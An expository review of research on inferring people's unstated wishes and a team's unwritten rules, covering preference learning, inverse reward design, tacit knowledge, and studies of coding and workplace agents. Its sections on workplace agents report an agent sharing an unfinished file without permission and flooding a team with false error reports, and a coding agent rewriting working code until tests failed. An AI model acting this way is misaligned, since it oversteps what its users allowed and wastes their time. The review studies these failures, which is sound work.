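Each of these explanations is a description of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because it has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. In one experiment, thinking about an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods. A realistic explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

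There is a proof that reversing both a person's wants and the planner that turns them into actions barely changes the length of the program describing them. A sensible account of someone's wishes is therefore about as simple as one in which they want the exact opposite and are systematically bad at getting it. The proof assumes a programming language that can express the reversal briefly, as ordinary languages can.

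The theorem shows that something other than behaviour and simplicity has to rule out the absurd explanations, which nobody would believe anyway. In practice, the trouble comes from explanations that are all believable. The payment team may have kept the index through five clean-ups because it is useful or because each programmer was afraid to touch it, and the record would look the same in both cases.

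In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit for people who learn by trial and error. Suppose a shopper tries several suppliers but notices only half of the successful deliveries. A supplier that succeeds 80% of the time then seems to succeed 40% of the time. The shopper will choose exactly as an unbiased person would if every supplier really were half as reliable, so someone who sees only the choices cannot detect the bias.

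An observer who can intervene may do better, but only with some biases. If the observer makes one option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, while someone with a strong enough confirmation bias discounts the evidence against their existing belief and keeps choosing it. This test does not identify the shopper who misses half of the good deliveries, because that shopper sees failures as accurately as anyone else.

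Evidence about someone's reasoning can also help show what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and she stays in. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same move in both cases, but the steps of her reasoning would show which she wanted.

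In software, a review comment such as "Keep this, the month-end report needs it" can distinguish a useful index from one that programmers are afraid to delete. Knowing only that the index survived isn't enough to tell the two apart. To rely on the comment, though, the reader must also assume that the person who wrote it was honest and accurate.

### What people assume about one another

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, nearly everyone assumes that a person who puts on a coat before going out in the snow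 wants to be warm. An AI system with the same assumptions could rule out many of the explanations that fit the behaviour equally well.

Language models appear to learn some of these assumptions from text. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) mention a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student preferred small classes, not a name earlier in the alphabet, although both explanations fit the choice. A standard statistical model gives neither explanation more weight.

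Wojtowicz and colleagues asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in pairs of films and pairs of actions in moral dilemmas. They condensed the reasons into ten dimensions for films, such as emotional depth and humour, and ten for dilemmas. They then learned each participant's preferences from 20 choices. Using only these dimensions, rather than ten random ones, improved predictions of unseen choices by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films.

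Random dimensions are fairly easy to beat. For films, ten dimensions that a purely statistical method picked predicted choices about as well as the language model's dimensions. The language model's dimensions did better for the dilemmas, so the benefit of human-like assumptions may depend on the subject.

Some participants could also confirm or remove the system's conclusions about their tastes. In one version of the film study, they clearly preferred the profile that used their corrections, but it didn't predict their choices any better. An agent that checks its guess by describing it to a manager should therefore be careful about treating the manager's agreement as proof.

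Other researchers use language models to fill in the formula directly. *Where and What* (2026) describes a system that recommends items in conversation. For each item, a model estimates how likely a user who wanted it would be to say, for example, "Any other options?" The system then infers which item the user most probably wants. A coding agent might similarly estimate how likely a team would be to keep an index it did not need.

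The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people behave. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found that language models expect people to behave more rationally than they do. The models seem to share this expectation with people, who also overestimate how rationally others act, so an assumption can be wrong even when models and people agree on it.

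This error could greatly change what an agent concludes about the index. Suppose the agent thinks programmers are so careful that a leftover has only a 0.3 chance of surviving each clean-up, instead of 0.6. The probability it assigns to the index being deliberate then rises from 0.71 to about 0.99, so it is nearly certain of a purpose behind what may be an oversight. Learning from data how people err would be better than assuming it, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an earlier attempt to do this as a separate step ran into significant practical problems.

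### Treating an instruction as evidence

An agent usually has an instruction as well as a history. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that an agent should treat the instruction as evidence of what someone wants, not as a definition of it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on their work and describes the true goal as something the designer knows only implicitly.

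People write instructions with certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to state a goal if it would lead to good results in those situations:

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the expected situations)

This is the exponential rule again, with writing an instruction as the action. Combined with a prior, it gives a probability for each possible true goal.

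In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She chooses its goal using maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later has to cross maps where 5% of the ground is lava, which Alice never considered. A robot that takes the stated goal literally may drive straight through the lava.

The robot can avoid this by considering which other goals would have worked equally well on Alice's maps. Those maps had no lava, so a goal that penalised lava would have produced the same routes as one that rewarded it. Her instruction is therefore good evidence of what she wants the robot to do about grass, but not about lava. The robot judges each possible route by how it would turn out under whichever of the remaining plausible goals is worst for that route, so it goes round the lava.

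Listeners reason similarly. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

In the simulations, this approach made the robot much less likely to enter the lava. The problem was harder when the robot first had to sort all terrain into the types that Alice had listed, since it could then mistake lava for a target. But a robot that avoids everything its designer did not anticipate will also avoid beneficial things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

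The shop manager who wanted a sales report at 2 a.m. was probably imagining a night when no other job needed that hour. On such a night, "at 2 a.m." and "before staff arrive" lead to the same result, so the instruction is weak evidence about which of them matters when several jobs compete for the time. An agent that recognised this could ask before moving the other jobs, but it would have to guess what the manager had been imagining. In the experiments, the researchers gave the robot the original maps, but specifications rarely list the situations their writers had in mind.

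An instruction and a record of behaviour can also clarify each other. *Masked IRL* (2025) teaches robots from demonstrations with spoken or written comments, and uses what the person did to resolve ambiguity in what they asked for.

### How courts and custom fill the gaps in contracts

Lawyers and economists have dealt with incomplete instructions for much longer than AI researchers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot's stated goal with a contract. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation, but in practice nobody can write one. People can't foresee everything, careful drafting costs money, and a court may be unable to check whether some conditions were met. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

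People sometimes leave gaps in contracts on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather decide then. A team may do the same with a specification. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the value of every possible answer to every possible input.

Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply terms that the parties left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays only for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks round it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. The Court of Appeal filled a gap of this kind in 1972 by reading the railway rule book in light of how railwaymen normally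 applied it.

Shah and colleagues' robot can infer that a vase should be avoided only if the vase has survived for a while in a place where someone might have broken it. The worker carrying the box will go round even a vase that arrived five minutes ago, because the worker relies on how people generally treat other people's property.

A fixed rule against breaking vases would not be enough. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred and that breaking it will harm their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict how a community would judge an action in its circumstances. They admit that penalties such as fines and lost jobs are hard to apply to a machine, and suggest that it should instead give a low value to actions it expects people to condemn.

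They also draw a lesson about incentives from economics. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a team that rewards a coding agent only for passing tests may get code that is worse in ways the tests don't measure.

Custom is less reliable when a team has its own reasons for departing from it. Most programmers would delete an index that looks redundant, and this is ordinarily good practice. But it would be a mistake if the payment team needs the index for a slow report at the end of the month. In the worked example, the prior of 0.2 comes from custom, and the five clean-ups are the evidence that this team may be an exception.

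## What language models pick up from the records of skilled work

An agent that relies on common practice will miss a team's exceptions, but it might learn them from records of the team's work, such as the support chats, emails and shared documents that many companies keep. In customer support, a language model trained on past conversations helped new workers catch up with experienced ones. Agents placed in office teams were much worse at following unwritten rules, even when they could read the team's chats and documents.

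### An assistant for customer-support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small American businesses. The company gave 1,636 of the workers an assistant built on GPT, OpenAI's language model, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The assistant followed each conversation, suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents, but the worker decided what to send.

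Workers received the assistant at different times, partly because only two people could train them to use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's output after receiving it with the change among coworkers who did not have it, adjusting for how long each person had been in the job. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a randomized experiment. But 22 workers picked at random for an earlier pilot had similar gains.

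On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, or about 0.3 more on a base of just under two. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, and the least skilled fifth gained 36%. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled fifth became no more productive, and slightly fewer of their chats ended with the problem solved.

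Skilled support workers have habits that are hard to put in a manual. For example, they often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong one. The assistant's makers trained it on past conversations labeled with whether the worker solved the problem, how long it took and whether the company considered that worker a top performer.

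Suppose many customers write "I can't log in". Some workers reset the password immediately, while others first ask what appears on the screen, and the chats that begin with the question end in a solution more often. A model trained to favour text that leads to good outcomes will tend to suggest the question. A beginner who sends it is using a skilled colleague's habit, although nobody has described it.

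This works because the company measured outcomes. A model trained on the same conversations without labels would learn to imitate all the workers, including the bad ones. The labels let the makers separate good conversations from bad without knowing what made them good. Much of what the online shop's payment team wants has no such measure. The team can count crashes, but a badly designed function may cause no trouble until someone needs to change it years later.

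Two more results suggest that skilled workers' habits spread. The similarity between messages from high-skilled and low-skilled workers was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it, particularly if they had followed its suggestions closely. Breakdowns were rare and did not happen at random, so the evidence from them is weaker than the main result.

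The assistant also improved workers' English and found documents for them, which probably explains part of the 15% gain. The researchers did not compare it with an assistant trained without the top workers' conversations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from those workers' unwritten skill.

The records could also become less useful over time. Top workers followed more of the assistant's suggestions as the months passed, although this seems to have made their conversations slightly worse. Later versions learn from those conversations, so if the best workers stop finding their own solutions, the assistant will have fewer new ones to suggest.

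Philosophers disagree about whether a model that learns this way has tacit knowledge. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Budding argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, although Davies had denied that neural networks could. Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne are more sceptical because of how physicists judge one another's papers.

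### How physicists decide what to ignore

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) begins with a survey that Collins published in 2014. He had sent several gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One physicist called it "professionally done", with clear figures. But they recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further.

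The physicists had never heard of the author, who had achieved little in science, or the journal, whose contributors mostly cited one another. They also mentioned the paper's style and said that arguments against relativity were long out of date. Collins added that the physicists' training had taught them where to direct their attention.

Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these judgments mostly by talking to other specialists in small, closed groups. They class the judgments as collective tacit knowledge. Models trained on text don't have access to these conversations, and they have the least information when an idea is new, because specialists discuss it before they write much about it.

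But several of the physicists' reasons leave written traces. An agent could look up the author's publications and count how often the journal's contributors cite one another. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar judgments from text alone, but they argue that it is hard to say how much self-citation is too much, and that a statistical filter would reject every radical idea along with the bad ones. This is a good objection to a fixed cut-off, but a model could also weigh several clues together, as the physicists did.

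Collins and Thorne tested this by asking a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, rather than by giving a model the fringe paper. All of the models correctly said no. They also tried a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the usual puzzle, one of three boxes contains a car and the others contain goats. A contestant picks a box, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. The contestant can then double the chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining box.

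A new version of the Monty Hall problem takes place after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave it to 20 models, including ChatGPT o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude and DeepSeek R1. All of them advised switching, and none considered that the contestant might want a goat. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted considered that possibility.

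They had left out four other human replies. Two gave only an answer, without mentioning goats, and two disputed the original puzzle. The test is also weak evidence about specialist talk, since anyone can read that goats provide milk. The models probably had the knowledge but did not treat it as relevant, because the familiar puzzle has a well-known answer. Collins and Thorne call this failure "overshadowing" and accept that it could have happened here.

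They also expect later models to solve the puzzle once people have written about it, so a correct answer from a newer model would count against their theory only if nobody had discussed the puzzle.

### Models that trust fringe papers

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, did give fringe papers to a model, but for a different purpose. They customised two versions of ChatGPT 5.1, one to answer questions about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of electromagnetic forces. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website for work outside the scientific mainstream, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream science.

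Physicists gave each answer to 11 questions a mark out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 6 and 10 on every question, while the customised versions nearly always scored 2 or less. The customised versions' answers were fluent enough that the non-physicist authors could not have spotted the difference without help.

The customised versions were following instructions, so their low marks don't show that a model cannot recognise fringe science. The ordinary version's marks suggest that a model can usually give the mainstream answer from published text when the science is settled. But the experiment does show a risk for companies that tell an agent to trust everything in a folder, because the agent may repeat an abandoned plan as confidently as a current one.

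Collins and colleagues also describe a less formal test that is closer to expert judgment. They asked several unnamed models to write an article about a discovery by LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, which had supposedly detected a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000. Only one or two models objected that neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO could not detect such a heavy black hole. The models may have known these facts, but the researchers had not asked them whether the discovery was possible.

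### Would access to the talk help?

Collins and Thorne think a model could soon join a group of physicists and learn from their conversations, as Collins did over 45 years. Collins has twice passed for a gravitational-wave physicist in tests, but they say he still lacked an apprenticeship in physics as a whole when judging papers, and they think a model in his position would lack it too. They also worry about models learning from speech in general, because scientists keep their discussions reliable partly by limiting who takes part.

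They have not tried this experiment. Workplaces offer a partial test because agents there can read some of what colleagues tell one another. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of conversation.

Written records often contain too little of what an agent needs to know. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organizations and surveyed 80 such people. Interviewees reported that agents could retrieve what a team had written down, but that the reasons for a design, old constraints and project conventions often stayed in developers' heads. One interviewee said that better searching would not help, because "I have to ask the developer why it was written this way". Giving an agent more of the repository did not solve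 the problem either, and could hide what mattered.

The model can ask questions if people set it up to do so, although the same interviewee said it has no way to ask. Some teams had their agents stop and consult a person when the agents lacked information, and 83.5% of survey respondents rated this effective. 83.8% approved of writing recurring conventions and pitfalls into files for agents to use. Lyu and colleagues surveyed the opinions of people who build agents and did not measure whether these practices improved the agents' work.

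### An agent in the team chat

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent with much better access. Over five months, more than 20 teams at a large technology company added it to their group chats. It could also read shared documents, file bug reports and join meetings, and it often acted without being asked. The researchers, who work at Google, interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

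The agent's mistakes often involved unwritten rules that colleagues took for granted:

| What the agent did | What colleagues understood | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|
| Cited old or speculative notes as if they were current | A document may show only what people thought when they wrote it | Edit dates and later discussion |
| Tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports | The vice-president did not handle individual bugs | Who had worked on earlier bugs |
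| Posted a link to an unfinished poster | Having access to a file does not mean having permission to share it | The owner's message about looking forward to showing it |
| Took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately objected to its tone | The joke was harmless | How the team usually talked |

The clues in the last column are suggestions, since Qadri and colleagues did not test what the agent could have worked out from them. If the suggestions are right, better access alone would not have prevented these mistakes.

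The agent repeatedly caused trouble by treating every document as equally current. It compared versions of a document and reported the changes between them as contradictions. One morning, a team's developers arrived to find many comments about supposed errors and lost time checking them. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody wanted, which it or a colleague might later mistake for settled plans.

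People, too, found it hard to decide who should be allowed to know what. One participant said that even engineers sometimes could not tell which information to share widely. The agent's developers stopped it from using private conversations in group chats. This protected confidences, but also kept the agent from acting on them discreetly, as a good project manager would. Some people moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to places where the agent could not read them, so its presence made the record less complete.

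The agent was useful when the task depended less on such judgments. A technical lead asked it for a good design document, and it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and everyone had overlooked. The lead approved the document. The agent also suggested a meeting when a chat discussion had gone on too long.

These stories come from interviews and do not show how often each mistake occurred. The agent's designers had also given it a lot of freedom to act. A more cautious agent with the same understanding might have left the vice-president alone, or asked before posting the poster. Some of the failures may therefore reflect when the agent acted more than what it could infer.

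### Finding a hidden rule in a group chat

In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) tested inference more directly. They placed a model in a simulated group chat with three or four characters played by another language model. The characters followed a rule that nobody had told the first model. In one chat, students respond to bad exam results with dark jokes. A newcomer who offers sympathy breaks the group's rule, and the others criticise or mock the message.

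Jacniacki and Bilski tested six models in 1,000 chats each, with up to eight turns per chat. They measured how often a model backed down within three turns of a reproach. They also measured the correlation between how many examples of the rule a model had seen before its first mistake and how many mistakes it made afterwards. A negative correlation would mean that more examples went with fewer later mistakes.

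| Model | Backed down after a reproach | Correlation between examples and later mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Only the correlations for Claude and Gemini were clearly different from zero. They suggest that these two models learned from watching the others, but they could also arise because some rules are easier to follow. A model with an easy rule may make its first mistake later, after seeing more examples, and also make fewer mistakes afterward, even if it learned nothing from those examples.

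Backing down is easier than understanding the rule, because an apology counts as backing down. Models backed down after 80.4% of direct criticisms but only 61.4% of mocking replies, so they often missed indirect disapproval. Claude drew reproaches in 547 of its 1,000 chats, compared with 573 for Mistral. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable because the model had to act before anyone had demonstrated the rule.

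The models' default style also interfered with following a group's rules. On average, they followed the rule 99.3% of the time when a group used informal address, but only 64.3% when it used formal address. They also complied more often with groups that wanted full answers than with groups that wanted short ones. A model that fits in with an informal group may therefore just be using its default style.

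*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using made-up rules that models were unlikely to have seen in training. One rule was to write "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer had to follow the group's rule before the other agents would share their reasoning about difficult exam questions. If it broke the rule, they replied only "No response."

Newcomers could not reliably learn such rules from a record of the last ten debates, even with a Claude Sonnet model. They did better with a separate step for inferring the rule and editing the answer to follow it, but results still varied widely between rules. Made-up words are an unusually hard test, since most workplace rules resemble something a model has read about, but they do show how much a model can learn from the group itself.

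The newcomers also copied habits that the group did not enforce. In one case, the rule required a particular symbol, but the other agents also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer inferred that every answer needed all four. Wynn and colleagues found that models kept copying unnecessary habits even when they were penalized for it.

Copying everything can be sensible when nobody knows which details matter, as with the short top lead on early lasers. But suppose the payment team's accepted changes all return amounts in pence and happen to begin with a long comment. An agent that copied both would produce changes that matched the team's, but if someone asked for shorter files, it would have no basis for cutting the comment and keeping the amounts in pence.

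## Writing unwritten rules down for coding agents at Meta

A team can spare an agent some of this guesswork by writing down which of its habits are rules. In April 2026, Meta described doing this for a large program whose conventions kept causing its coding agents to fail. Afterwards the agents needed fewer steps, but Meta did not report whether more of their changes were correct. Other studies from 2026 suggest that written rules help most when the existing code suggests the opposite, and that outdated rules can do harm.

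### Edits that compiled and were wrong

The program is a data pipeline, a chain of stages that each pass their output to the next. It has more than 4,100 files in three programming languages, spread over four repositories. Adding one data field means changing six parts that must stay consistent with one another.

Meta's agents often produced code that compiled, meaning that the computer could turn it into a working program, but that was "subtly wrong". Meta gives two examples of rules they did not know:

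- Two configuration modes use different field names for the same operation. Anyone who swaps the names gets wrong output and no error message.
- Dozens of values carry the label "deprecated", which programmers use for things that nobody should use in new code. People must never remove these values, because the format in which the pipeline stores or sends data still depends on them.

Common practice is a misleading guide to the second rule, as it was for the database index that looked redundant, because programmers often label something deprecated so that they can delete it later.

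### Fifty agents and 59 short files

Meta used more than 50 specialized agents to read the program and write guides to it:

1. Two agents mapped the code. Eleven more read every file and answered five questions about each module, or part of the program.
2. Two agents turned the answers into context files.
3. Critics reviewed the files in three rounds, and four agents made corrections.
4. Eight agents improved the system that directs a request to the right tool.
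5. Three agents tried out more than 55 queries, phrased as five types of user might ask them.
6. Four agents covered the remaining folders, and three final critics tested how everything worked together.

The five questions were what the module configures, how people usually modify it, which non-obvious patterns make a build fail, how it depends on other modules, and what "tribal knowledge" its code comments contained. Meta learned the most from the last question. In all, the agents found more than 50 non-obvious patterns. In one, a stage gives a field a temporary name, a later stage changes it, and code that refers to the wrong name fails silently.

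The 59 finished files are each 25 to 35 lines long. Each contains commands to copy, the three to five files that matter most, the non-obvious patterns and references to related guides. An agent loads a file only when it is relevant. Meta says all 59 together take up less than 0.1% of a modern model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. This appears to be a mistake, because at about 1,000 tokens each, one file would take up 0.1% of a million-token window and all 59 would take up about 6%.

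In a preliminary test on six tasks, agents used roughly 40% fewer tokens and tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a search) when they had the files. Getting guidance on complicated changes used to take about two days of research and questions to engineers, and now takes about 30 minutes. The critics' average score for the files rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5.

None of these figures measures whether the agents' edits became correct, which was the original problem. An agent may make fewer tool calls because it finds the right file sooner or because it stops looking sooner. The critics were also agents, so a misreading they shared with the writers could survive all three rounds. A more direct test would be to give agents tasks in which a hidden rule matters, with and without the files, and count how often they break it.

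### What was really in the engineers' heads

The agents found this knowledge by reading files, although Meta describes it as having "previously lived only in engineers' heads". The most productive question was about code comments, so somebody had already written part of the knowledge down where few people would come across it. The code itself held traces of the rest. For example, anyone can see that the two configuration modes use different field names by comparing them, but a newcomer has no reason to do so.

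Most of this knowledge falls under mismatched salience on Collins's first list, since engineers who have used both modes for years would hardly think to mention the names. A few patterns may have been unrecognized, since an agent that reads every file could spot a regularity that no engineer had noticed. None of Meta's examples is ostensive or uncognized, because each can be stated in a sentence. They are therefore more like the photocopier technicians' tips than like knowing the right amount of grease to put on a thread.

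Meta reports that its guides cover 100% of the modules, but this means only that every module has a guide. Nobody knows how many rules had left no trace for the agents to find. Gholinejad (2026) points out in *Superintelligent Software Engineering* that even when an agent infers a decision correctly, it cannot tell whether the team has since reversed it. Engineers could check the patterns for gaps and mistakes, but Meta's account mentions only agents as reviewers.

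### Whether context files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents with and without context files. It used 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones, whose developers had written their own context files.

| Who wrote the context file | Projects | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | Popular | −0.5% | +20% |
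| A language model | Lesser-known | −2% | +23% |
| The developers | Lesser-known | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files. The agents spent the extra money on more testing, searching and reasoning. They followed the instructions. For example, they used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the project, which most of the files contained, did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

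Meta replies that models already know famous projects from their training, so a guide adds nothing. This does not explain why model-written files did no better on lesser-known projects. Meta could make a stronger argument from the study's design. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the lesser-known projects' task descriptions in precise detail, which left less for a context file to add. They also judged success by tests, and code can pass its tests while breaking a convention. They advise writing down only what an agent would not find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions, and Meta's list of non-obvious patterns comes close to this.

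Khatri (2026), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. Any effect was smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents failed because they designed features badly or connected the code wrongly, and more information about the project would not have fixed these mistakes.

Context files look much more useful when researchers measure whether agents follow a convention. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with two solutions that worked equally well, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. The agents shared the same default choices, but when the existing code consistently did the opposite, they copied the code in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers then tested whether agents in four open-source repositories would make a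 choice that contradicted the existing code. None of 120 attempts both worked and made that choice without a written rule, compared with 117 of 120 when the rule was in the context file.

No agent could have found that rule by studying the code, because every example there contradicted it. When the code already shows a convention, agents mostly pick it up from there, so a written rule does little to change what they do.

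### Whether agents obey written rules

A rule has to change what an agent does, but agents sometimes comply only by coincidence. If a model always ends with a short summary, its compliance with a rule requiring one doesn't show that the rule had any effect. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to separate following a rule from complying by coincidence. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules placed in project files, user requests and other sources of instructions. They also ran tasks without particular rules to see what the models did by default.

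The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the applicable rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against their defaults. The second range matters more to a team, which has little reason to write down what an agent would do anyway. Both ranges are approximate, because a language model helped judge 86.8% of the results, and a different judge agreed with the original on only 62.1% of a small sample.

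Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied real projects instead. They matched 6,541 commits (saved changes to a project) made by agents with the context file in force at the time. A model wrote a short program to check each instruction, and 2,053 instructions had at least one relevant commit.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. These figures exaggerate the split because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so the result had to be always or never. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents still always or never followed 86.2%. If this pattern is real, a team can find most of its ignored rules by checking a few commits.

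But the checking programs were often wrong. Voria and colleagues examined 94 by hand and found that only 67 checked what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example, such as a sample file name, as a requirement. Such a program would mark an agent as breaking an instruction that it had understood correctly. Other programs tended to report compliance when they had nothing to check, so the true average could be higher or lower.

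### Rules that go out of date

Context files are fairly accurate about where things are. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 references to files and folders in 3,346 open-source projects and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. When a code change made a reference wrong, someone corrected or removed it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit. Gholinejad reports a much higher figure for popular repositories, where between 9.5% and 22% of the paths in a typical file did not exist. But that count was automatic, and when Ghimire and Damian reviewed their own apparent errors by hand, more than half were harmless, such as placeholders.

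They found a different problem with rules about which parts of a program may use which others. Of 184 such rules, 33 were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. One project banned a standard library from its business code, even though that code used it in 107 places. The team was probably describing the program it wanted. Ghimire and Damian consider this a form of intent debt, because the file records a goal without marking it as one.

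In other projects, the code changes but the instruction file doesn't. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the file required one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

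Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the context file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a command hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

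That sentence is right for an outdated file but would mislead an agent when the file describes a goal. In the project that banned the library, an agent following the sentence would use the library in a 108th place. Xu and Wu tested only outdated files, so their result does not show how often the sentence would do harm in real projects.

Suppose the online shop's context file requires amounts in pence, but the gift-voucher code uses pounds. The file may be out of date, or the team may be halfway through converting to pence. Ghimire and Damian suggest that a rule should state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The team could write, "New code uses pence. The voucher code still uses pounds until we convert it." An agent can then use the right unit in each place, but the rule will be out of date if the team finishes the conversion and doesn't delete the second sentence.

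Every few weeks, Meta checks again for broken file paths and missing coverage, and repeats the critics' review. Checking paths is easy, but a rule can be out of date even if every path in it exists. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a specification for combat calculations that still used fields the project had replaced. An agent followed it and connected the damage calculations to the old system. The code looked right, and the mistake appeared only in testing. The project now has a program that warns an agent when code changes but the matching document does not.

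Such a warning helps only if the change is in the code. Meta's deprecated values might become safe to delete once the last system that needs them shuts down. If another team owns that system, shutting it down may not change anything in the pipeline's repositories.

### Choosing which rule applies

Writing everything down can produce long files, but a long file may not make an agent more likely to overlook a rule. McMillan (2026) tested this in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, with 1,650 sessions of Claude Code. The agent had to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. Neither the file's length, which ranged from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in the file had a detectable effect on compliance. Within a session, however, the odds that the agent included the comment dropped by about 5.6% on average with each further function, though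 the decline was uneven.

McMillan's rule applied to every function, so the agent never had to decide whether it was relevant. Real files contain rules that apply only sometimes and may conflict. Suppose one of Meta's files also told agents to remove unused code. If an agent found a deprecated value with no apparent use, one rule would tell it to delete the value and another to keep it. The writer could add that the rule for keeping values takes priority, but someone may later deprecate a value that was never part of the stored format, and the agent would keep it unnecessarily. Each addition covers only the cases its writer thought of, which is Collins's point about rules for applying rules.

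In Huang and colleagues' tests, models followed conditional rules 79.7% of the time, slightly more often than plain commands and prohibitions (76.0%). But those rules stated their conditions explicitly. An agent handling the deprecated value has to know why the team keeps such values before it can tell whether this one is an exception.

Meta's short files reduce the number of rules an agent has to consider at once, but which rules it applies then depends partly on which file it loads. An agent tidying one module may not load the guide to another module that uses the first module's data, and would then delete a value without seeing the rule against it.

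## Coding agents that infer a project's unwritten rules

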